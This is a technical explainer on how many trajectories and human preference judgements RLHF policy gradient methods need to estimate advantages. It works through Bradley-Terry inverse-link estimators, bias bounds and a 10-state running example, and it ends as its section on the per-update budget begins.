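# How many trajectories and human preference judgements are needed to estimate value functions in policy gradient training

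## What has to be estimated, and what counts as a sample

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent's situation changes and it receives a numerical reward that measures how good the step was. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Policy gradient methods improve a policy by making many small changes to its parameters, each in the direction that raises the expected total reward.

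For many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer or doing a graceful backflip, nobody can write down a formula for the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard way of adapting language models to what people want, instead has an evaluator compare two pieces of behaviour and pick the better one. The policy gradient still requires numerical rewards, so the method has to estimate them from these choices. How much behaviour and how many choices this takes is a statistical question.

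### The quantities in the update

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, a distribution $\rho$ of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a language model, *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt and the dialogue so far, and the action as the model's response.

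A trajectory $\tau$ is one recorded run of a policy, a sequence of states and actions of length $H$. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t).$$

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return when the agent starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. The advantage function is the difference between them, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$.

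Suppose a policy picks among four actions with equal probability, and the four action values are 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9. The value of the state is their average, 1.0, so the advantages are +0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1. An improved policy should take the first action more often and the last two less often. The policy gradient theorem turns this into a formula. In the version that Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give for a policy with parameters $\theta$,

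$$\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; A^{\pi_\theta}(s,a) \right].$$

Here $d$ is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each state. The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ points in the direction that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$, and the advantage sets the size and sign of the step in that direction.

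The theorem also holds with $Q$ in place of $A$. Subtracting $V(s)$ from $Q$ doesn't change the expected gradient, because $V(s)$ is the same for every action and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ averages to zero over the policy's own actions. That average is zero because it equals the gradient of the sum of the action probabilities, which is always one. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that subtracting $V$ yields almost the lowest possible variance, but that in practice one must still estimate the advantage.

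Some methods need only a table of advantages. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) uses the natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. The policy has one parameter per state–action pair. Without the safety constraint, each update just adds a multiple of $A(s,a)$ to the parameter for $(s,a)$.

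Their simulation has 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9, which makes 40 advantages to estimate. The running example uses those dimensions, with each reward between 0 and 0.2, so returns lie between 0 and 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. The target is to estimate each advantage to within 0.1. In the four-action state above, errors of that size could at worst make the best action appear tied with the second best. Stopping a trajectory after $H$ steps omits at most $2 \times 0.9^H$ from the return, which is less than 0.0005 at the 80 steps used in the simulation.

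### From returns to votes

A judgement is one binary answer by one evaluator, usually to the question which of two trajectories is better. Evaluators disagree, so the theory treats the answer as random, with a probability that depends on the difference in returns:

$$\Pr(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_0) = \sigma\big(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_0)\big).$$

The increasing function $\sigma$ is the link function. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, assume that the designer knows it and that $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, so evaluators are equally likely to prefer either of two equally good trajectories. The most common choice is the logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which gives the Bradley–Terry model, named after Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper on paired comparisons.

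In the running example, the votes are not very decisive. Two trajectories whose returns differ by 0.1, the target error, split the evaluators 52.5 to 47.5. A difference of 0.5 splits them 62 to 38. Even a difference of 2, the largest possible, gives the better trajectory only 88% of the votes.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives a set of assumptions about evaluators under which the Bradley-Terry model holds for responses to a prompt. Every response has a fixed true score. Each evaluator adds a personal bias to each score and picks the response with the larger total, with no further randomness. The difference between an evaluator's biases for the two responses follows the standard logistic distribution. The first response then wins whenever its lead in true score exceeds the net bias against it, which happens with probability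 equal to the logistic function of the lead. If the difference in biases is normally distributed instead, the result is the probit model, which goes back to Thurstone in 1927.

The word "standard" fixes the unit in which rewards are measured. If every reward in the running example were multiplied by five, returns would run up to 10, and evaluators would prefer the best trajectory to the worst 99.995% of the time. The range of 0 to 0.2 therefore assumes that evaluators don't come close to unanimity on any pair.

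Evaluators can also judge a single trajectory, for instance by saying whether a response is harmless. Liu et al. and Chen et al. both treat this absolute judgement as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory whose return is a threshold $b$, so the probability of a yes is $\sigma(R(\tau) - b)$.

### Two totals with different prices

When rewards are visible, "sample complexity" usually means the number of trajectories. *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026), for example, counts one trajectory for each call to its gradient estimator. When a method also uses human feedback, the human judgements are counted separately. Trajectory complexity is the number of trajectories the method needs to reach a stated accuracy, and query complexity is the number of human judgements it needs.

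These totals can grow at different rates. Chen and colleagues prove that their algorithm, which keeps every policy it runs within safety limits, needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-6} + d^3\varepsilon^{-5}$ trajectories and $\varepsilon^{-8} + d^5\varepsilon^{-7}$ judgements, up to logarithmic factors. Here $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $d$ is the number of policy parameters. Once $\varepsilon$ is small enough for the first terms to dominate, halving it multiplies the trajectories by 64 and the judgements by 256.

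Trajectories and judgements take different amounts of effort to collect, because a trajectory comes from running a policy and a judgement requires a person to read or watch two trajectories. A second opinion on the same pair takes that time again, though it needs no new trajectory. Where a simulator exists, designers usually run many copies in parallel, as Poiani, Metelli and Restelli (2023) point out in *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Reinforcement Learning*. The paper sets its budget in single steps, since a long trajectory takes more computing than a short one. The difference in effort is smaller on a physical robot, where a trajectory takes real time and wears out parts.

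Whether training uses more trajectories or more human judgements depends on the method. In *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024) cite experiments by Christiano and colleagues (2017) in which human feedback amounted to less than 1% of the data from the agent's interactions with its environment. Du and colleagues explain that human feedback is used only to estimate the reward, and that this estimate stays fixed while the agent goes through many policy updates and trajectories.

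By contrast, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues can require many more judgements than trajectories. At each update it runs $N$ trajectories from each of the 10 states and $N$ from each of the 40 state–action pairs, which requires a simulator that can start anywhere. Then $M$ evaluators compare each of the $40N$ resulting pairs of trajectories. Each update therefore uses $50N$ trajectories and $40NM$ judgements for helpfulness alone. With $M = 64$, one of the settings in their simulation, there are about 51 judgements per trajectory.

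### What "accurate to within ε" means

Papers use the same letter for at least four targets, and their totals are not comparable until one knows which target is meant.

The running example uses the strictest requirement on the estimates themselves, which is an error of at most $\varepsilon$ at every state–action pair. This is hard to meet at pairs that the policy rarely visits.

A small average error under some distribution of states and actions is easier to achieve, and ordinary regression comes with guarantees of this form. But the value estimate for a state-action pair that makes up a thousandth of the data can be wrong by 2, the whole range of returns, and add only 0.002 to the average absolute error. If the policy later changes and visits that pair often, the old average is no longer relevant. Guarantees of this kind therefore include a factor for coverage, which is how well the data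 represent the states and actions that the policy to be evaluated visits. Agarwal and colleagues express this factor as a ratio between two distributions over states.

One can also bound the error of the estimated gradient directly, without a table of advantages. Guarantees for the end of training then often concern the size of the true gradient. Zhang and Ying, for example, look for a policy with $\|\nabla_\theta V\|^2 \le \varepsilon$. Because $\varepsilon$ bounds the squared length, a value of 0.01 allows a gradient of length up to 0.1, and a number of samples that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ under their definition grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ if $\varepsilon$ bounds the length itself. A small gradient does not by itself guarantee a good policy. For policies with a separately adjustable probability for each action in each state, Agarwal and colleagues prove that it implies near-optimality,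 but only if the states that the policy visits adequately cover those that an optimal policy would visit.

A user ultimately cares about the shortfall, $V^{*}(\rho) - V^{\pi}(\rho)$, where $V^{*}$ is the value of an optimal policy. Bounds on the estimation error can be converted into bounds on the shortfall, but the conversion sometimes multiplies the error by a large factor. For approximate policy iteration, an older method that repeatedly switches to the actions with the highest estimated values, Agarwal and colleagues list a shortfall of order $\varepsilon_\infty/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\varepsilon_\infty$ is the worst error in any action value. At a discount factor of 0.9, that multiplies the error by 100. An error of 0.1 then gives a bound of 10, which is uninformative in a problem where no return exceeds 2.

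Any finite random sample can be unrepresentative, so a guarantee also needs a failure probability, $\delta$. Du and colleagues ask for a policy whose shortfall is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Others bound the expected shortfall; Liu and colleagues, for instance, bound its average over training. If the shortfall cannot be negative and its expectation is at most $\varepsilon$, then by Markov's inequality it exceeds $\varepsilon/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound in expectation therefore guarantees only that the shortfall is at most $20\varepsilon$ with probability at least 0.95.

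### The benchmark: what it costs when rewards are visible

Suppose the designer can see the rewards after all. To estimate $V(s)$, run the policy $N$ times from $s$ and average the returns. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that an average of independent quantities strays from its expectation. If each return lies between 0 and $B$, and $\hat V$ is the average of $N$ of them, then

$$\Pr\big(|\hat V - V| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2N\varepsilon^2}{B^2}\right).$$

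Set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solve for $N$:

$$N \ge \frac{B^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

In the running example, $B = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With $\delta = 0.05$, this gives 738 trajectories for one value. Halving the error quadruples that number, while cutting the failure probability from 5% to 0.1% only about doubles it. Poiani and colleagues extend the inequality to trajectories of unequal length and show that, for a fixed budget of steps, it is better to stop some of them early, because the first rewards carry the most weight.

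An advantage is a difference between two averages, one over trajectories that begin with action $a$ and one over trajectories that follow the policy from the start. Both averages are noisy, so Hoeffding's inequality now gives $N \ge (B^2/\varepsilon^2)\ln(2/\delta)$ for each batch, or 1,476 trajectories from the state–action pair and the same number from the state. To estimate all 40 advantages to within $\varepsilon$ at once with 95% confidence, we can allow each a failure probability of 0.05/40, which raises $N$ to 2,952. There are 50 batches, 10 for the states and 40 for the pairs, so one policy update takes 147,600 trajectories and no human judgements.

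That figure is a worst case and far too high for most problems, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the returns. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 and successive states are nearly independent, which is roughly what the randomly drawn transitions of Liu and colleagues produce, the standard deviation of a return is only about 0.13. About seven trajectories are then enough to estimate a single value, compared with the 738 given by the inequality. The bound is reasonable when returns sit at the extremes. If half are near 0 and half near 2, about 385 trajectories are needed.

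### What comparisons can reveal

If votes replace the visible rewards, the absolute level of $V$ can no longer be estimated, because the probability of a vote depends only on $R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_0)$. Adding 0.5 to the return of every trajectory changes none of these probabilities, so the shift can't be detected from any number of votes. In the running example, adding 0.05 to every reward produces this shift, since it raises the return of a long trajectory by 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5. Every $V$ and every $Q$ rises by 0.5, but the advantages don't change.

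For the policy gradient this is no loss. Let $\tau_1$ start with action $a$ in state $s$ and follow the policy afterwards, and let $\tau_0$ follow the policy from $s$ throughout. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_0)\right] = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s) = A^\pi(s,a).$$

A method that can recover return differences from votes, by applying the inverse of the link function to the observed vote share, can estimate advantages. It can also estimate the difference in value between two states if evaluators compare trajectories that start in different states. If they only compare trajectories that start in the same state, the votes can't determine this difference, because adding a separate constant to the returns from each starting state wouldn't change any vote. In language models, the starting state is the prompt, and annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt, although Sun and colleagues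 find no inherent benefit in this restriction.

Votes can carry information about the level if trajectories differ in length. Du and colleagues let trajectories end at random and assume that evaluators compare undiscounted sums of rewards. Adding a constant $k$ to every reward then shifts each comparison by $k$ times the difference in length. The assumption is demanding, because evaluators would have to credit a trajectory by just the right amount for each extra step.

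Absolute judgements are the more practical remedy. Averaged over trajectories, they identify $V(\rho) - b$, the distance from the threshold. Liu et al. and Chen et al. need them because a safety constraint applies to the absolute level of harm, and a vote that one response is less harmful than another does not show whether either is acceptable.

### Two routes from votes to an update

On the reward-model route, the designer fits one reward function to all the labelled pairs and then treats it as if it were the visible reward. The calculation for visible rewards then applies, and further trajectories need no more human judgements. But the fitted function must be accurate on trajectories nobody has judged. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with the public chatbot arena, where 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, enough to give each model its own score. Reward modelling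 often has only one comparison for every two responses, so a response's score must come from its features. An error in the fitted function carries over into every value that depends on it.

The direct route uses no reward model. At each update it collects new trajectories and judgements and converts them directly into advantages, as Liu and colleagues do, or into a gradient, which Zhang and Ying estimate by comparing the current policy with a slightly altered copy. This avoids several known problems with fitted rewards, including overfitting. However, an advantage applies only to the policy that produced the trajectories, so evaluators have to judge new trajectories each time the policy changes.

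## Turning votes on one pair into a return difference

For every pair of trajectories, the direct route collects votes from several evaluators and uses a formula to convert the split of their votes into an estimate of the return difference $x = R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_0)$. The number of evaluators needed depends heavily on how one analyses the error. For the running example, one published bound requires about a million judgements per pair, and another requires 173.

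### The inverse-link estimate

The procedure of Zhang and Ying, which Liu and colleagues also use, has four steps. In the first two, $M$ evaluators independently pick the better of the two trajectories, and the algorithm computes the share $\hat p$ who picked $\tau_1$.

Third, it limits this share to the values possible under the preference model. In the running example, $x$ lies between −2 and 2, so the true probability $p = \sigma(x)$ lies between $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$ and $\sigma(2) = 0.881$. The algorithm moves any share outside this range to the nearer end.

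Fourth, it applies the inverse of the link function. For the Bradley–Terry model the inverse is the logarithm of the odds:

$$\hat x = \sigma^{-1}(\hat p) = \ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}.$$

Suppose the first trajectory's return is 0.5 higher than the second's, and 62 of 100 evaluators prefer the first. The estimated return difference is $\ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49$, which is close to the true value. But votes vary between panels, and roughly three in four panels of 100 would cast between 57 and 67 votes for the better trajectory, giving estimates from 0.28 to 0.71.

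The limit in the third step matters when the vote is lopsided. If 93 of 100 evaluators agree, the log-odds are 2.59. No two returns can differ by that much, so the algorithm records a difference of 2. If all 100 agree, the log-odds are infinite, and without the limit, any average that included that vote would be infinite too.

The estimate's noise is its variation from one panel to the next. Its bias is the gap between $x$ and the average estimate over all possible panels. An advantage estimate averages over many pairs, which reduces the noise but not the bias. The calculations below allow 0.05, half of the target error, for bias, and assume that evaluators vote independently and with exactly the probabilities that the link function gives.

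### The first bound

Zhang and Ying bound the average size of the error, and Liu and colleagues restate their result for discounted returns. If $B$ is the largest possible return,

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat x - x| \;\le\; L\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{M}} + \frac{2B}{M^2}.$$

$L$ is the largest slope of the inverse link over the possible range. The slope converts an error in the vote share into an error in the return difference. For the log-odds, the slope is $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 at an even split and rises towards both ends. In the running example, the slope is largest at the ends of the range, so $L = 1/(0.881 \times 0.119) \approx 9.52$. An error of one percentage point in the share therefore changes the estimate by about 0.04 for an even pair and by about 0.095 for the most lopsided one.

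The proof considers two cases, depending on whether the share is close to its expectation $p$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share lies within $\sqrt{2\ln M/M}$ of $p$ with probability at least $1 - 1/M^2$. Limiting the share to the permitted range cannot move it further from $p$, because $p$ lies in that range. In this case the error in $\hat x$ is at most $L$ times the error in the share, which gives the first term. Otherwise, the error is at most $2B$, because both $\hat x$ and $x$ lie between $-B$ and $B$. This second case has probability at most $1/M^2$, which gives the second term.

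With $B = 2$ and a permitted error of 0.05, the second term is negligible and the condition becomes

$$M \;\ge\; 2\left(\frac{9.52}{0.05}\right)^2 \ln M.$$

The smallest solution is about 1,003,000 judgements for a single pair of trajectories.

This number is large mostly because the proof uses a loose bound. The first term treats every panel's vote share as if it were off by $\sqrt{2\ln M/M}$, a deviation that almost no panel produces. With a million votes, that is more than ten standard deviations of the share. A simpler proof uses the standard deviation itself, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/M}$, which is at most $1/(2\sqrt M)$. The average error is then at most $L/(2\sqrt M)$, and 9,072 judgements are enough. Using Hoeffding's inequality instead multiplies the number of judgements by $8\ln M$, or about 110 here. Chen and colleagues avoid it in their own analysis by using the variance of the vote noise,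 which is at most $L^2/(4M)$.

### Bounding the bias alone

Even 9,072 is more than needed if the aim is only to control the bias. The average size of the error is a valid but loose upper bound on the bias because it also includes the noise.

The bias exists because the inverse link is curved. Suppose the true probability is 80%, so that $x = \ln 4 = 1.39$. A panel that votes 85% produces an estimate 0.35 too high, and a panel that votes 75% produces one 0.29 too low. Both votes are 5 percentage points from the true probability, but the average of the two estimates is 0.03 too high. The log-odds curve bends upwards above one half and downwards below it, so the estimate tends to exaggerate differences in both directions.

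A second-order expansion makes this precise. Let $f$ be the function that converts shares into return differences, and expand it around the true probability:

$$f(\hat p) = f(p) + f'(p)(\hat p - p) + \text{remainder}, \qquad |\text{remainder}| \le \frac{L_2}{2}(\hat p - p)^2,$$

where $L_2$ is the largest size of the second derivative. Now take expectations. The middle term vanishes, because the share of votes is right on average. This leaves

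$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\hat x] - x\big| \;\le\; \frac{L_2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p)^2\big] \;=\; \frac{L_2}{2}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{M} \;\le\; \frac{L_2}{8M}.$$

The error of order $1/\sqrt M$ was all in the middle term, and it averages to zero. What remains falls as $1/M$.

The expansion needs a function that is smooth over every share a panel might produce, from 0 to 1. Limiting the share breaks this condition, because the slope drops abruptly from 9.52 to zero at a share of 0.881. The bare log-odds break it too, because their slope becomes infinite as the share approaches 1. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the limit with a straight line. Inside the possible range they use the inverse link as before, and beyond each end they continue along its tangent:

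$$f(p) = B + L\,(p - \sigma(B)) \quad \text{for } p > \sigma(B),$$

with the mirror image at the lower end. The slope now stays at 9.52 beyond the end of the range, so it has no jumps, and it changes by at most $L_2$ per unit of share over the whole interval from 0 to 1.

With this extension, the panel that voted 93 to 7 produces an estimate of 2.47, and a unanimous panel produces 3.14. Neither difference is possible in the running example, but these overestimates are useful because they can offset the underestimates from other panels. When the true difference is 2, about half of all panels vote more than 88.1% for the better trajectory. Limiting the share records all of these as exactly 2, while panels below 88.1% still pull the average down. Under a normal approximation to the votes, the average then falls short by roughly $1.2/\sqrt M$, which is more than 0.08 with 173 votes. Reducing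 the shortfall to 0.05 takes roughly 550 votes.

The second derivative of the log-odds is $(2p-1)/(p^2(1-p)^2)$. It is largest at the end of the range, where it equals $0.762 \times 9.52^2 = 69.1$. The condition $69.1/(8M) \le 0.05$ gives $M \ge 172.7$, so 173 judgements per pair are enough.

The three bounds compare as follows in the running example:

| Judgements per pair | Average error, first bound | Average error, from the standard deviation | Bias, with tangents |
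|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.62 | 1.19 | 0.54 |
| 64 | 3.43 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 256 | 1.98 | 0.30 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.048 | 0.0009 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.000009 |

At 16 judgements the first bound is uninformative, because two numbers between −2 and 2 can't differ by more than 4, and at 64 it is hardly better. Yet when Liu and colleagues ran their advantage-based algorithm with 16, 64 and 256 evaluators per pair, most of the improvement came between 16 and 64, and the results for 64 and 256 were nearly identical. Their algorithm limits the share instead of using tangents, but the two methods give the same estimate whenever the share falls inside the possible range, as it nearly always does for pairs of similar quality. The drop from a million judgements to 173 therefore comes mostly from better analysis, though the change to the estimator matters for pairs of very different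 quality.

Even 173 is more than most pairs need. For a pair well inside the range, the leading term of the bias is

$$\frac{2p-1}{2p(1-p)M} = \frac{\sinh x}{M},$$

where $\sinh x = (e^x - e^{-x})/2$. At a difference of 1, this comes to 0.007 with 173 votes. At a difference of zero the bias vanishes altogether by symmetry.

However, 173 votes are too few to estimate the return difference of any one pair to within 0.05. The standard deviation of a single estimate is then about 0.15 for an even pair and 0.23 near the ends of the range. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 1,600 votes for an even pair and about 3,800 near the ends. 173 votes are enough only because the noise averages out over pairs. The proof requires each error to be bounded for this averaging, and Chen and colleagues show that no single estimate can be off by more than $L$.

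### How the cost grows with the return range

Both bounds depend on the largest difference in returns that evaluators might face. For the Bradley–Terry model,

$$L = 2 + e^{B} + e^{-B},$$

so the largest slope grows exponentially with the largest return. The largest second derivative is close to $L^2$ once $B$ is more than about 3. The number of judgements in either bound therefore grows roughly as $e^{2B}$, and each additional unit of return multiplies it by about seven. For a bias of at most 0.05:

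| Largest return $B$ | $L$ | Judgements per pair, first bound | Judgements per pair, with tangents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 258,000 | 30 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 1.0 million | 173 |
| 5 | 150 | 360 million | 56,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 12 trillion | 1.2 billion |

A range of 10 corresponds to rewards five times as large as in the running example, so it would be reasonable to allow five times the bias, or 0.25. Even then, the better bound still requires about 240 million judgements per pair.

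A handful of votes shows which trajectory is better, but near-unanimous votes contain little information about how much better it is. When two returns differ by 10, only about one evaluator in 22,000 prefers the worse trajectory. The estimate depends on the number of dissenters, and a panel needs at least about 22,000 evaluators before we can expect even one. At a difference of 5, a panel of 100 is unanimous about half the time. When it is unanimous, the algorithm that limits the share records a difference of 10, and the tangent version records 11.

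Pairs of similar quality don't have this problem. The slope is 4 at an even split, whatever the range of returns, and only 4.3 at a difference of 0.5. Even if returns could reach 10, a panel of 100 would estimate a difference of 0.5 with a bias of about 0.005.

The figure of 22,000 matters only if evaluators see pairs that far apart. If returns cluster with a standard deviation of about 0.13, as in the benchmark with visible rewards, about 95% of pairs have a slope below 8.5 even after every reward is multiplied by five. The published bounds use the worst slope anywhere in the range because they make no assumption about how returns are distributed. They are far too pessimistic when returns cluster, but would be less so for a task where each run either succeeds completely or fails, because many pairs would then be near the ends of the range.

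The exponential growth is easy to overlook in the published results because they write $L$ as a constant. Zhang and Ying's headline count of judgements appears to grow only as the cube of the trajectory length $H$. But they allow returns up to $H$, so under the Bradley–Terry model $L$ is about $e^H$, or about 485 million for the 20-step episodes in their experiments.

Liu and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1 in their theory. With a discount factor of 0.9, returns can be as high as 10, so the constant multiplying their vote-error term is about 22,000.

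The sharper lemma of Chen and colleagues has the same problem in their synthetic experiment, where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.85. Returns can reach 6.67, so $L$ is about 788 and $L_2$ is about 619,000. With 64 evaluators per query, the larger of the two panel sizes they tried, the bound on the bias is about 1,200. Their algorithm still kept every policy within its safety limits, which suggests that the actual bias was much smaller than the bound.

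### Why one vote per pair is not enough

The inverse-link estimate doesn't work with only one evaluator per pair, even when new trajectories are easy to generate and the number of pairs is very large.

After one vote the share is either 0 or 1, so the estimate can take only two values. If the algorithm limits the share, these are −2 and 2 in the running example, and the average estimate is

$$2\,\sigma(x) - 2\,(1-\sigma(x)) = 2\,(2\sigma(x) - 1).$$

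The average is 0.49 for a true difference of 0.5, which is nearly right, but it is 0.92 for a difference of 1 and only 1.52 for a difference of 2. With the tangents, the two values are −3.14 and 3.14, and the averages for the same three differences become 0.77, 1.45 and 2.39. Using more pairs doesn't remove these errors, because the computed average gets closer to these wrong numbers.

Changing the values the algorithm assigns to a yes and a no doesn't solve the problem, because the average estimate is always a linear function of $\sigma(x)$, and $x$ is not. The best choice for differences between −2 and 2 is about ±2.45, which still overstates a difference of 0.92 by 0.13 and understates a difference of 2 by the same amount.

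Adding a second vote on each pair does not change the bias. The estimate is zero when the two votes disagree, and its average over the three possible outcomes equals the one-vote average. In general, the average estimate from $M$ votes is a polynomial in $\sigma(x)$ of degree at most $M$. The log-odds function is not a polynomial, so more votes can reduce the bias, but no finite number can remove it for every $x$.

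The problem arises entirely because the link is curved. Zhang and Ying mention a linear link among the alternatives to Bradley–Terry. If the probability of a vote were $1/2 + x/4$ for differences between −2 and 2, scoring each vote as ±2 would give exactly the right difference on average. The logistic function is close to that line near zero, which is why the one-vote estimate with the share limited did so well at a difference of 0.5. With a wider range, it would do worse. If returns could reach 10, the same method would score each vote as ±10 and turn a difference of 0.5 into an average of 2.4.

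The bias can reverse the sign of an advantage. Suppose that in some state the current policy almost always earns a return of 0.4, while a rarely chosen action earns 2 in 22% of runs and 0 in the rest. The action's average return is 0.44, so its advantage is +0.04 and the policy should choose it slightly more often. But an evaluator who sees one run of each kind prefers the policy's usual behaviour 50.4% of the time. With one vote per pair and the vote share limited, the estimated advantage approaches −0.016 as the number of pairs grows, so the update makes the better action less likely.

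The action is better because it occasionally wins by a large margin, but a single vote records a win and not its size. Pooling the votes from all the pairs before applying the inverse link also gives −0.016, because the pooled share mixes large wins with small losses. With 173 votes on each pair and the tangent extension, the estimate tends to a value within 0.005 of the true advantage.

The convergence theorems have the same structure. In the bound of Zhang and Ying, the number of votes per pair and the number of pairs appear in separate terms, so adding pairs can't reduce the vote term. The advantage-based bound of Liu and colleagues doesn't contain the number of pairs. A single vote still leaves error under this bound, even though the vote-error term, $L\sqrt{\ln M/M}$, is zero at $M = 1$. The underlying proof requires at least three votes, and the theorem drops the term $2B/M^2$, which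 is negligible for large panels but would by itself be 4 in the running example.

A reward model can still learn from one vote per pair, because training adjusts a single reward function until its predicted probabilities fit all the votes together. This doesn't require converting any individual pair's vote share into a return difference.

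## Averaging over trajectories to get advantages and values

Even if a panel's votes gave the exact return difference between two trajectories, a lucky trajectory could make a poor action look good. An advantage is an expectation over all the trajectories the policy might produce, so the direct approach has to average over many pairs. The designer must choose between judging more pairs and collecting more votes on each.

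### The advantage estimator

The algorithm of Liu and colleagues estimates every advantage afresh at each policy update. For one state $s$ and one action $a$, it takes five steps:

1. Run $N$ trajectories of length $H$ that start in $s$, take action $a$, and then follow the current policy.
2. Run $N$ trajectories of length $H$ that start in $s$ and follow the policy throughout.
3. Pair the first trajectory of one batch with the first of the other, the second with the second, and so on, and ask $M$ evaluators which trajectory in each pair is better.
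4. Apply the inverse link to each pair's share of votes, $\hat p_n$, to get an estimated return difference, $\hat x_n$.
5. Average the $N$ estimates:

$$\hat A(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \hat x_n, \qquad \hat x_n = \sigma^{-1}(\hat p_n).$$

This average approaches the advantage as $M$, $N$ and $H$ grow in turn. As $M$ grows, each estimate $\hat x_n$ approaches $x_n$, the pair's true return difference. As $N$ grows, the average of the $x_n$ approaches their expectation. As $H$ grows, this expectation approaches the advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$.

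The algorithm computes one baseline from $N$ trajectories starting at $s$ and uses it for all four actions. If those trajectories are unusually good, all four advantage estimates are too low by roughly the same amount. This shared error does almost no harm, because the policy's action probabilities depend only on differences between the parameters for the same state. An error target of 0.1 for each advantage is therefore somewhat stricter than necessary for the update.

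Liu and colleagues also asked the evaluators which trajectory is more harmless. With the absolute judgements described next, one update takes $81NM$ judgements, about twice the $40NM$ needed for helpfulness alone. The budgets below include only the helpfulness judgements.

### Values from absolute judgements

For its safety constraint, the algorithm must also check whether the policy's expected harmlessness reaches the required level $b$. It runs $N$ trajectories from randomly drawn starting states and asks $M$ evaluators whether each trajectory is acceptable. Inverting the share of yes answers for trajectory $\tau_n$ gives an estimate of $R(\tau_n) - b$. Averaging these estimates over the $N$ trajectories gives an estimate of $V(\rho) - b$, the margin by which the policy meets the requirement.

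Liu and colleagues liken this kind of feedback to reinforcement learning with once-per-episode feedback, which Chatterji and colleagues studied in 2021. In that setting, the learner sees no rewards during an episode and receives one binary answer at the end. Their simulation generates the absolute answers from the same kind of logistic model.

An absolute judgement can be easier to invert than a comparison. Returns in the running example range from 0 to 2, so two returns can differ by as much as 2, but no return is more than 1 away from a threshold of 1. The vote shares for absolute judgements therefore stay closer to an even split, and 30 votes per trajectory keep the bias within 0.05, while comparisons need 173 votes per pair. A threshold of 0 or 2 would remove this benefit.

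### Three sources of error

The error of an advantage estimate splits exactly into three parts:

$$\hat A - A = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[x_n] - A}_{\text{truncation}} + \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_n \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat x_n \mid \text{pair } n] - x_n\big)}_{\text{inversion bias}} + \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_n \big(x_n - \mathbb{E}[x_n] + \hat x_n - \mathbb{E}[\hat x_n \mid \text{pair } n]\big)}_{\text{sampling noise}}.$$

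The truncation error depends only on $H$. If $B$ is the largest possible return, stopping after $H$ steps lowers each return by between 0 and $B\gamma^H$. Because truncation lowers both trajectories' returns, the difference between them is wrong by at most $B\gamma^H$. Liu and colleagues add the two errors instead of letting them offset each other, so their bound is twice as large.

With the tangent extension of Chen and colleagues, the inversion bias is at most $L_2/(8M)$ for every pair, and therefore also for the average over pairs.

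The sampling noise has expectation zero. Part of it comes from variation between runs and part from variation between panels. Let $S^2$ be the variance of the return difference between the two trajectories of a pair. The variance that the votes add is at most $L^2/(4M)$, and averaging over $N$ independent pairs divides the sum by $N$. The average size of the total error is therefore at most

$$B\gamma^H + \frac{L_2}{8M} + \sqrt{\frac{S^2 + L^2/(4M)}{N}}.$$

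Liu and colleagues' bound doesn't contain $N$ because it covers only the first two parts, which don't depend on the number of pairs. But an estimate from one pair with 173 votes can have a standard deviation of about 0.8, eight times the target error.

### The budget for one update

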